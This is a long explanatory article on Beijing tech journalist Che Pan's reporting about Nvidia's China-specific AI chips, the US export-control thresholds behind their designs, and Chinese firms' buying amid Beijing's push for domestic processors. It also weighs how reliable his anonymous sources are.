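# Che Pan's reporting on Nvidia's chips for China and the Chinese firms that buy them

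## Che Pan, his sources, and the chips at issue

Che Pan is a technology journalist in Beijing who covers semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, from 2020 until early 2025, and then moved to the news agency Reuters. Much of his work is about the sale of processors to Chinese companies by Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips. These processors, called graphics processing units (GPUs), were first developed for video games and later proved suited to the calculations used to train and run AI models.

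Since 2022 the US government has restricted which GPUs Nvidia may sell in China because it says they could help modernise the Chinese armed forces. Nvidia designed versions that stayed within the limits, and Chinese firms bought them. Some firms also obtained banned chips through unauthorised sellers, while Beijing pressed the same firms to use Chinese processors instead. Che Pan covers this as news, and the positions in his stories are those of the companies and officials he reports on, not his own.

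The terms of the trade are still changing. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had not designed for China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. His administration eased the licensing rules in January 2026, and on 16 November it began to require licences for sales to buyers in certain third countries that it suspects of passing chips on to China, according to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), an explainer on the dispute inside Trump's cabinet. A day later Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

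### How the exclusives are built

Che Pan covered China's economy at Caixin, a Chinese business news group, before he joined the SCMP. In the last months of 2024 he filed about three stories a week there, most of them under his name alone. The bulk of these use stock exchange filings, government statistics, or reports from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic devices apart to see who made the components. They need no inside access, and readers can check them against the same documents.

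His exclusives are harder to judge. They usually cite one or more unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and reveal little about them beyond their number. Readers cannot tell whether two sources heard the news from the same third person, or what either stood to gain. Some reports cite only one person, including his November 2024 report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would stop making advanced AI chips for clients in mainland China.

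His reports on coming government decisions, though, can soon be checked against events, and two from that winter give some idea of how good his sources were. On 28 November 2024 he reported, citing two people, that Washington was about to put roughly 200 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. The blacklisting came within days but covered 140. On 12 December, again citing two people, he reported that the US would issue a rule before the end of the month to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips through third countries. No rule came in December. He wrote on 3 January that it might arrive in President Joe Biden's last week in office, and the administration announced it on 13 January, a week before Biden left. Both times his sources knew what Washington was preparing but got a detail wrong, the number of companies in the first case and the date in the second. That is a respectable record,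 but it is also a reason to trust the figures in such stories less than the main claim.

Chip distributors are another regular source. They know before most people which chips are on sale and at what price, but they also benefit from talk of scarcity, and readers cannot allow for that if they don't know the source's name.

Company notices seem firmer than either because there is a document, but the company can deny having issued it. This happened with the first Reuters story on Nvidia's China trade to carry Che Pan's name. In late March 2025 he, Liam Mo, Fanny Potkin and Brenda Goh reported that H3C, one of China's largest server makers, had warned clients of a possible shortage of the H20, then the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. Their evidence was a client notice "seen by Reuters". The first version of the story said H3C had not immediately responded. The later version,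 *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*, added a statement in which H3C denied that it or any of its departments had issued the notice.

Reuters did not retract the rest of the report. An outsider cannot tell whether the document was false or whether it was real and the company disowned it out of embarrassment. The story also cited an unnamed distributor of AI servers who said that H20s were scarce, but that supports the claim of a shortage, not the authenticity of the notice. Later events don't settle the question either, because in April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 at all, which separately reduced supply.

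A company's own account sometimes confirms part of an exclusive. That same April, *Huawei readies new AI chip for mass shipment*, by Potkin and Che Pan, cited two people who said that the Chinese technology group Huawei would start mass shipments of its Ascend 910C processor as early as May. Huawei presented its chip plans in public in September, and *Key products in Huawei's AI chips and computing power roadmap* (Che Pan and Goh, 2025) described the 910C as the company's current chip on the market. The roadmap therefore confirms that the chip went on sale, but not whether mass shipments began in May.

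Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, owns the SCMP, Pan's former employer, and is a large customer of Nvidia. The SCMP disclosed the ownership in its news stories, for example when it ran Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, which named Alibaba's cloud unit among the users of the new chip. This is a real conflict of interest, but it could bias coverage either for or against Nvidia. Alibaba wants Nvidia's chips, and it also has a design unit, T-Head, whose processors compete with them, as Ann Cao noted in *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*, another SCMP story with the same disclosure. The conflict does not apply to Pan's later work at Reuters, which Alibaba does not own.

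### The rule of October 2022 and the A800

Washington first acted in August 2022, when it barred Nvidia from selling the A100, a data centre GPU from 2020, and the newer and faster H100 to customers in China without a licence. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which added a new entry, 3A090, to the US list of controlled goods. Exporters needed a licence to send any chip under that entry to China, and BIS said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial".

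The entry covered a chip only if it met two conditions. One concerned interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more over all inputs and outputs, excluding traffic to memory. This speed matters because the largest AI models do not fit on one GPU. Developers spread the work over thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results and spend part of their time waiting if the links are slow.

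The other condition concerned computing power. BIS set the limit at 4,800 on a measure that it later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

The bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and at 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The first gives 312 × 16 = 4,992 and the second 624 × 8 = 4,992, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting whichever speed looks smaller. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. These do not count.)

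The A100 had a TPP of 4,992, 4 per cent over the limit on computing power, and its links ran at exactly the 600 GB/s threshold. BIS had evidently set the limits with that chip in mind. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing either, and it changed the one that mattered less to customers. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s and its TPP unchanged.

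Che Pan reported on Nvidia's new A800 chip for the SCMP in November 2022, in *Tech war*. He credited Reuters, which had already revealed that the chip existed. Nvidia had then confirmed the news, and its spokesman said that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". That phrase addresses a specific point of law, because the entry applied both to chips that had the forbidden link speed and to chips that could be programmed to reach it. A slower software setting, which a buyer might undo, would not have been enough.

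Che Pan added an account from a Beijing chip distributor, who told the paper that it was already promoting the A800 to Chinese clients as an alternative to the A100. The distributor is unnamed, but if the account is true, the replacement had reached the sales stage about a month after the rule came out. That fits Nvidia's statement that production had begun in the third quarter. He also gave the commercial reason for the hurry. China brought in about 25 per cent of Nvidia's sales, and the company had estimated the quarter's losses from the ban at about US$400 million.

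Nvidia used the same method in March 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100. The SCMP's story on the chip carries a Reuters byline, not Che Pan's. The H800 showed the weakness of the 2022 rule more clearly than the A800 had. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the H800 kept that figure. Nvidia cut only the link speed, from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. A chip with more than three times the permitted computing power could therefore go to China without a licence because its links were slow.

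Good engineers could work around slow links. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the company's success partly reflected failures in how the US had first implemented its controls, but also credited DeepSeek with genuine technical advances.

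### The rule of October 2023 and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had come to a similar view of its first controls well before that. In October 2023 it published a revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November and replaced the technical limits in entry 3A090. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the bureau explained that chips below the old limits had still been useful for training. The revision also extended the controls to many more countries, and to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China, to stop Chinese firms from taking delivery at foreign subsidiaries.

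In the decisive change, noted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the test. A data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at 15,832, had passed the old test only because their links were slow enough. Both now became illegal to sell in China without a licence, and Chinese buyers lost their main lawful supply.

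BIS replaced the link test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match one large banned chip. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A second tier of controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

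These numbers explain the otherwise odd specification of the H20, the chip Nvidia introduced for China after the new rule. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just 32 points below the start of the second tier. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, a little under the relevant limit of 3.2. Nvidia could hardly have offered more computing power on that silicon without crossing one of these thresholds.

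| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits | Licence for China under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

By this measure the H20 has 15 per cent of the computing power of the H100, and of the H800 that Chinese companies had been buying until then. With the link test gone, Nvidia had no reason to slow the connections, so it gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the A800 or the H800. The rule set no limit on memory either, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80. Chinese customers could buy the H20 openly or choose a Chinese alternative, the most prominent being Huawei's Ascend line.

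## The case for selling and buying China-specific chips

The H20 had a fraction of the H100's computing power, but Chinese companies bought it in bulk. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than US$12 billion, according to Reuters.

Nvidia has a financial reason to sell chips designed for China, which accounted for US$17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its revenue in the financial year to January 2025. Redesigned chips let it earn that money legally. When the A800 appeared in 2022, the analyst Wayne Lam said it made "ample business sense" to reconfigure a product to avoid the restrictions, The Express Tribune reported. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China could be worth US$50 billion to the company if it could offer competitive products there.

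Nvidia also has an argument aimed at Washington. It and other critics of the controls say it is better to keep Chinese developers on its chips than to let them switch completely to rivals such as Huawei, according to Reuters' *Chinese tech giants pursue Nvidia AI chips despite Beijing's warning* (2025). Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's own software platform, and moving that work to another maker's chips is costly. The argument suits Nvidia, and it assumes that a hold on Chinese developers is worth more to the US than the computing power they gain from the chips. Supporters of the controls reject that assumption.

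The case for buying is that Chinese customers had no domestic chips as good as Nvidia's. In 2022, industry insiders saw no immediate substitute for Nvidia's GPUs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why the US Nvidia chip ban is a direct threat*. Two years later, Pan reported that even a government-backed think tank advised Chinese data centres to choose Nvidia if they could, because of the cost of moving to domestic chips.

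### The rush before the October 2023 ban

Chinese firms had learned from the first US ban to stockpile. In 2022 Pan and Qu reported in *US tightens export rules with ban on Nvidia, AMD* that companies without enough inventory would struggle to find alternatives and have to make do with less efficient chips. The carmaker Xpeng said it already had years of reserves. By October 2023 Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

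The SCMP covered the second ban in *US ban on tailor-made Nvidia and Intel chips hits Beijing's AI ambitions*. A republished copy carries no byline, so the story may not be Che Pan's. Hours before Washington published the new rule, Chinese GPU vendors sent potential buyers a notice urging them to order A800 and H800 modules as quickly as possible. The newspaper saw the notice and two vendors confirmed it was genuine, which makes it better evidence than the H3C notice of 2025, but it proves only that the sellers were in a hurry. The SCMP also described big orders from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, which came earlier, during the year's enthusiasm for AI.

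Some buyers seem to have had more than a few hours' notice. An insider at a Chinese server company said the company had learned of the ban at the start of October, according to TrendForce's *China's Related Companies Brace by Stockpiling Due to New U.S. Chip Ban* (2023), which drew on the Chinese outlet CLS. Deng reported in *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia's AI chips* that Inspur, China's largest server maker, said it had been "actively stocking up" because supplies were tight all year.

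Buyers who ordered late could not be sure of getting their chips. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that US officials had put it into effect immediately for the company's products. That put about US$5 billion of Chinese orders at risk. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline.

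A Beijing distributor of Nvidia products told the SCMP that without replacements for the two chips "we will be left with nothing to sell". An employee of H3C said few Chinese companies could match American AI processors in hardware quality or software. Both had a business interest in Nvidia's chips, though H3C could in principle have built servers around Chinese ones. Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint said renting computing power from foreign cloud companies was another option, but thought Beijing's data security rules would complicate it.

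Inspur's shares fell 10 per cent the day after the announcement, the most the Shenzhen exchange allowed in one day, so they might have fallen further without the limit. Investors evidently expected Inspur to lose sales. The fall is weaker evidence that Chinese chips were inferior, because a company that builds servers around Nvidia's products would lose business during a changeover even if good substitutes existed.

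Hongxin, a circuit board maker, told investors it was contacting several Nvidia distributors to buy chips before supplies ended. It had already ordered more than 9,000 chips from the Shanghai start-up Enflame for a data centre in Gansu province, and it said tighter US restrictions would leave more room for domestic products.

In November a sales manager at a major Beijing distributor told Pan, in *Nvidia to tailor another set of chips for China clients*, that Nvidia had developed the H20 and two less powerful chips, the L20 and L2, as replacements. CLS had reported the news first, and Nvidia had not yet confirmed it, but the H20 did go on sale. Rhodium Group, a research firm, had interpreted the October rules as a warning to chip designers against designing products for China, because the rules would eventually restrict those products too. The rules did restrict the H20 in April 2025, but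 by then Nvidia had sold it for more than a year.

### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Chinese demand looked uneven in late 2024. That October Che Pan reported that China's rush to build AI data centres risked an oversupply of computing power. DeepSeek then gave investors a new reason to doubt demand for Nvidia's chips, in China and elsewhere, by producing models that rivalled leading American ones, apparently with fewer and weaker chips.

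Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by about US$600 billion. The next day, Zhou Xin and Che Pan wrote in *What DeepSeek's success means for Nvidia and costly GPU-driven AI growth* that the company was the first major casualty of DeepSeek's success. The shares were already recovering in early trading, but analysts told the reporters that perceptions of Nvidia's role in costly AI development had shifted.

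The investors' fear makes sense if the amount of AI work stays the same, but more efficient models may increase it. One analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If a new model needs a fifth of the computing power for each answer, demand for chips still rises once people want more than five times as many answers. Cheap models can have this effect because developers train a model once, but each later use, called inference, requires additional computing. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) reported that Nvidia responded to the sell-off with a similar argument, saying that models like DeepSeek's required "significant numbers" of its GPUs.

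In February Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had significantly increased their orders for the H20, and that smaller companies in healthcare and education were adopting servers equipped with DeepSeek's models. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, took this as a sign that better models were increasing the need for computing. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, most people in the Chinese industry considered the H20 the strongest option for inference on performance and cost.

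Stockpiling could also explain the orders, because US officials had been considering restrictions on the H20 since January. Reuters' sources attributed the surge mainly to DeepSeek. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since either fear of a ban or a rise in users could lead a company to order more chips.

Nvidia secured US$18 billion of H20 orders between the start of the year and mid-April, according to The Financial Express' *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*. At the average price implied by the 2024 estimates, about US$12,000, that is roughly 1.5 million chips, about 50% more than Nvidia shipped in all of 2024.

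So in China, cheaper models did not reduce demand for chips, at least in the short run. The longer-term effect is less clear. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at Forrester, told Nolan that Nvidia would see no immediate effect because it already could not meet demand, but that its competitors AMD and Intel could gain a foothold in the cheaper part of the market.

### The H3C notice

Che Pan and three Reuters colleagues published the H3C exclusive a month after the agency's report on rising orders. In a client notice that Reuters saw, H3C said it had almost run out of H20s and expected new shipments by mid-April. It said supply after 20 April was uncertain because of changes in raw material policy, shipping disruptions and production problems. H3C would distribute the incoming chips on a "profit-first principle", giving priority to stable, long-term customers with higher-margin orders, so a small company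 that wanted a few servers to run DeepSeek's models would presumably have waited longest.

After publication, H3C denied authorship of the disputed document, but it did not say that it had plenty of H20s. The denial most weakens the claims about H3C's stock, the profit-first rule and the date of 20 April, which all rest on that document. Nobody can safely cite them as the company's position.

Other evidence supports a wider shortage. The server distributor quoted in the same story said suppliers had promised him chips but sold them to others at higher prices before he could buy them. This resembles the allocation rule in the notice, although he was describing the market and not H3C in particular. The surge in orders that Reuters reported in February also makes a shortage likely.

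Supply did become uncertain in April, as the notice had warned, but not for the reasons it gave. The notice cited geopolitical tension in general terms and did not predict a licence requirement. US officials told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 would need an export licence for China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia made this public the next day, at about the time H3C was supposedly expecting new chips.

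The author probably had no inside knowledge of the American decision. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Financial Express, that major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting H20 deliveries by the end of the year and that Nvidia's sales team in China appeared not to know about the decision. The chips were already in short supply, and the licence requirement came close to banning their sale to China.

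### The H20's ban and return

The requirement led Nvidia to write off US$5.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and Huang said that the company had also walked away from US$15 billion in sales. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, agreed with Nvidia that Washington was in effect pushing the company's customers towards Huawei, which would improve its chips and software as it gained users.

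In May, Mo and Goh (2025) reported that Nvidia was planning to meet the new limits in its usual way, with a weaker version of the H20. In July, days after Huang met Trump, the company announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the original chip. Chinese firms scrambled to order it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. ByteDance and Tencent were submitting applications, and one source said that Nvidia had set up a "whitelist" on which Chinese companies could register for purchases. He Hui of the research firm Omdia still expected buyers to keep diversifying their suppliers because relations between the two governments remained so uncertain.

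Permission did not quickly lead to sales. Reuters' *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* reported that the Commerce Department began issuing licences in August. Fortune (2025) reported that the government expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return, but that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said late that month that the government had not published a regulation to that effect. Nvidia had still not begun shipping under the licences in early September, and Beijing then blocked the H20.

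Customers made their fullest case for buying Nvidia's chips during this period. In September, four people with knowledge of procurement told Reuters that demand for the chips remained strong because the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough. Three others, who worked in engineering at Chinese technology firms, said Nvidia's chips also performed better. More Chinese production would end the shortage but not necessarily the performance gap.

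The companies were also willing to pay for a better chip than the H20, which then sold for US$10,000 to US$12,000. Nvidia was planning a successor, the B30A, at about double the price, and one source said it would be up to six times as powerful. On those figures, the same amount of computing power would have cost as little as a third of what it did with the H20.

After Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million of the chips at about US$27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia demanded full, nonrefundable payment upfront, according to Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*. The following month, Beijing told some firms to pause their orders, partly to stop them from stockpiling before it had decided on its policy, RTÉ reported.

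### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

Most H200s were still out of reach, so the largest buyers turned to a lesser product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at about US$11,400 each, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), an October Reuters exclusive with no byline. Nvidia designed the card for powerful professional computers, not large data centres, and it falls within the US limits. The companies want it mainly for inference, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), which draws on the same Reuters report.

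A year earlier, Chinese firms had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D. They thought it too expensive for its performance, according to Kwon (2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, a South Korean account of the orders. They also hoped that Washington would allow something better. Since then, the computing shortage has continued and that hope has faded. The change of heart suggests that the companies want these cards because they cannot get enough better ones, not because the cards are especially good.

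Chinese buyers probably ordered more cards than they need. Their orders totalled more than 6 million, while one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Another said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order far more than they can use, unless they must pay in advance, as they had to for the H200.

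Early deliveries may be even smaller. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* estimated that Nvidia could supply about 1 per cent of the order, or some 60,000 cards. Radar Digital, a technology site, gave a similar estimate for the period to early 2027, so the figure may be consistent with the higher one, which covers a longer period.

Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed a plan on 13 October to buy 20,000 of the cards, Kwon reported. The company warned shareholders that shortages and foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery.

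## Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips, and the resistance to it

Besides Washington's limits and Nvidia's shortages, Chinese buyers face pressure from Beijing to choose Chinese processors. Officials have applied it since at least the summer of 2024, at first with quiet advice and later by stopping Nvidia's chips at the border.

Beijing's main argument is that Washington can cut off an American product whenever it likes. Chinese commentators who oppose buying the H200 cite Washington's sudden halt to H20 exports in April 2025, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's account of the debate inside China.

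Officials also want to create a market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon need orders to pay for better designs, and programmers have little reason to write software for chips that few companies use. When companies buy from Nvidia because Nvidia's chips are better today, they help keep Chinese chips behind, so Beijing has a reason not to leave the choice to buyers.

In 2025 Beijing added a security argument. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, raised concerns that the H20 might have "backdoors", hidden functions that would let an outsider control a chip or take data from it. The next day a People's Daily commentator imagined electric cars suddenly losing power on the highway, according to Asia News Network's *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator offered no public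 evidence of one. The worry had some basis, though, because American legislators had proposed that year to make exported AI chips report their location.

Chinese chips protect a buyer from US restrictions only if Chinese companies can make them without foreign help, and in late 2024 Che Pan reported several reasons to doubt that they could. The research firm TechInsights had found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Industry insiders told Pan that China had no substitute for South Korean high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. The co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, said US restrictions kept his company from taking full advantage of the demand for AI chips.

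Customers have practical reasons to stay with Nvidia, starting with the cost of moving their CUDA programs to other chips. One commentator quoted in Asia News Network's *Demand for Nvidia's H20 chip lacklustre in China* thought Ascend chips could rival the H20 technically but worked with a narrower range of AI models. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, judged in *Domestic substitution in AI chips* that Chinese chips were neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work, and the government has offered data centres energy subsidies to compensate.

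The scarcity has continued. Earlier in 2024 Pan had written that Huawei's rise would depend on how quickly it could increase production. In March 2026 analysts still considered SMIC's yields, the number of good chips from each wafer, weak. SMIC was then the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). A second company, Hua Hong, was preparing a production line with an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month.

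### Samples from Huawei and advice from officials

Che Pan reported in *Huawei's AI chips take another step forward* (29 September 2024) that Huawei had offered samples of its new Ascend 910C to large Chinese server companies for testing. One of his two sources, a distributor of Huawei's AI chips, said Huawei was also offering the chip to big internet firms that bought heavily from Nvidia. The distributor had a reason to promote the chip, but the claim was modest, since testing a sample does not commit a company to buying. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek and other start-ups were reportedly using the 910C for inference by April 2025.

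Che Pan reported Huawei's claim that developers had used its Ascend products to train about half of more than 70 leading Chinese language models. "Train" could mean anything from a model's whole training to a short final stage, and the only source for the claim is Huawei, which sells the products.

Eight days later, in *China advocates use of local AI chips*, Pan cited two sources who said the authorities had informally advised companies to give Chinese AI chips priority over Nvidia's, but had not officially banned the H20.

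Bloomberg's *China Urges Local Companies to Stay Away From Nvidia's AI Chips* (Li, Hawkins and Wu, 2024) first reported the guidance on 28 September, nine days before the SCMP. A fuller account in the Taipei Times (2024) named the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as one of several regulators that had issued "window guidance", the Chinese term for official instructions without the force of law. The sources said Beijing chose this form because it did not want to handicap its own AI start-ups or worsen relations with Washington. It would still tolerate foreign chips where a company needed them to build the best possible AI.

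Some companies took advantage of that tolerance, rushing to buy more H20s before an expected American ban while also buying Huawei chips to please Beijing, according to one source in the Taipei Times account.

Che Pan's story therefore confirmed guidance that had already been reported. The confirmation is weaker if he and Bloomberg spoke to the same people, which readers cannot rule out. Officials published no text of the instructions, so readers cannot check either account against it.

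### A state institute recommends Nvidia

A week after his story on the guidance, Pan reported what looked like the opposite advice in *Chinese think tank recommends Nvidia chips for data centres*. The think tank was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the ministry that Bloomberg's sources had named. It suggested that data centres could choose Nvidia's A100 and H100, which Washington had barred from China two years earlier.

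CAICT's advice was narrower than the headline suggested. It recommended the two banned chips "if the conditions allow", and said that a data centre with limited needs could choose the H20 or a Chinese alternative. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese think tank advises data centers to stick with Nvidia AI GPUs* omits both conditions but gives more of CAICT's reasoning. CAICT argued that moving a model from Nvidia's GPUs to Chinese ones involves complex engineering because the hardware and software differ, and that work is harder to share out in data centres that mix several makers' equipment, so more of the equipment sits idle.

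The recommendation conflicts less with the guidance when read in full. Officials were discouraging purchases of the H20, and CAICT treated the H20 and Chinese chips as equally acceptable for smaller jobs. It clearly preferred Nvidia only for demanding work, for which Bloomberg's sources had said Beijing would tolerate foreign chips. CAICT was also giving technical advice, and its engineers may not have been involved in the ministry's talks with companies.

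The choice of models under a US export ban is odder, but Chinese law did not forbid a data centre in China to run an A100. Many Chinese companies had bought A100s legally before the ban in August 2022. The H100 went into full production only after the ban, so a data centre on the mainland is unlikely to have obtained one unless somebody broke the US rules.

CAICT later followed its own advice on a small scale. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that searched Chinese government documents, lists a contract that the institute awarded between July 2025 and January 2026 for four A100s for a communications management platform. The contract suggests that CAICT meant its advice, but it does not prove smuggling, because four chips could easily have come from old stock.

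### Idle data centres

Idle data centres were already a side effect of the pressure to buy Chinese chips. In *China sees glut of AI data centres as GPU mismatches exacerbate weak demand*, on 10 October, Pan reported that companies and local governments had built or were building more than 250 data centres, and that many stood idle. Helen Fang of HSBC told him that idle centres tended to be too small or too far from the largest cities. An employee of an AI chip start-up said provincial governments gave little thought to how the centres would operate once built.

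Che Pan wrote that many government-backed projects had "tacit orders" to favour domestic processors and memory, which made the problem worse. Experts told him that Chinese hardware from different brands was harder to configure, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said domestic GPUs worked only with certain models. A company that wanted to use a foreign model had to find Nvidia cards and could not use the government's centres.

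This explains how China could have both too much computing power and too little. In Jixi, a coal-mining city near the Russian border, the local government agreed to a 14 billion yuan (US$1.98 billion) data centre that would use only Chinese suppliers. Such a project adds to the country's total computing power but doesn't help a developer in Beijing whose software runs on CUDA. The internet companies that wanted Nvidia's chips were also spending far more than local governments. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites projected capital spending of more than 130 billion yuan in 2024 by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, against at least 27.5 billion yuan by local governments and state enterprises from January to October, though the records of government and state enterprise spending are very incomplete.

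Che Pan's story cited a state research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their central processing unit (CPU) capacity. That figure is poor evidence of how busy the GPUs were, because CPUs are general-purpose processors. Better evidence of unused capacity came in 2025, when Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with the three big state telecoms companies to link thousands of local government-backed data centres. More than 100 projects had been cancelled the year before, according to Developing Telecoms.

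### The retaliation of December 2024

Beijing's next moves were public. On 3 December, a day after Washington blacklisted 140 Chinese companies, four state-backed industry bodies called on their members to be wary of American chips. The bodies represent internet companies, chipmakers, carmakers and telecoms operators, but cannot forbid them to buy anything. Xinmei Shen, Coco Feng and Pan opened their article by describing the appeal as a call to "shun" US chips, but the headline used the word "caution", which leaves companies much more room to keep buying.

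On 9 December Shen and Pan reported that China's market regulator had opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's US$6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that connects servers. China had approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later barred Nvidia from supplying them with some products, so Nvidia risked violating China's condition by obeying American rules.

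A day later, Che Pan and Ann Cao reported that experts thought the fine could reach US$1 billion. Chinese law allows a fine of up to 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year, and Nvidia's sales in China were about US$10.3 billion in the financial year to January 2024. Nvidia could have afforded a US$1 billion fine, which was less than a tenth of its estimated H20 revenue for 2024.

The investigation has been more useful to Beijing as a bargaining tool. In September 2025, during trade talks with the US in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antitrust law and said it would investigate further. In November the White House said Beijing had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies. It is unclear whether the regulator has formally closed Nvidia's case.

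### From advice to orders

Chinese companies still ordered H20s in record numbers in early 2025. Beijing pressed harder that summer, after Washington banned the chip and then allowed it again. In the weeks before 12 August, officials sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They objected most strongly to its use in government or national security work, including by private companies.

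In some of the letters, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of local chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems, according to a longer version of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). A company that has to justify each purchase to a regulator may well stop buying H20s, even without a ban.

Beijing was also setting quotas. According to PC Gamer, an adviser to the data centre industry told the SCMP that a Shanghai target for domestic chips had become mandatory across the country. The target was for more than half the chips in the city's computing centres to be domestic by 2025. The adviser was the only source for the claim that it had become mandatory nationwide.

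In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. The order had little effect on them, because few had wanted the card at its price. A day later Huawei, usually secretive about its chip business, announced long-term plans for faster processors, and Tencent said it had "fully adapted" its AI infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

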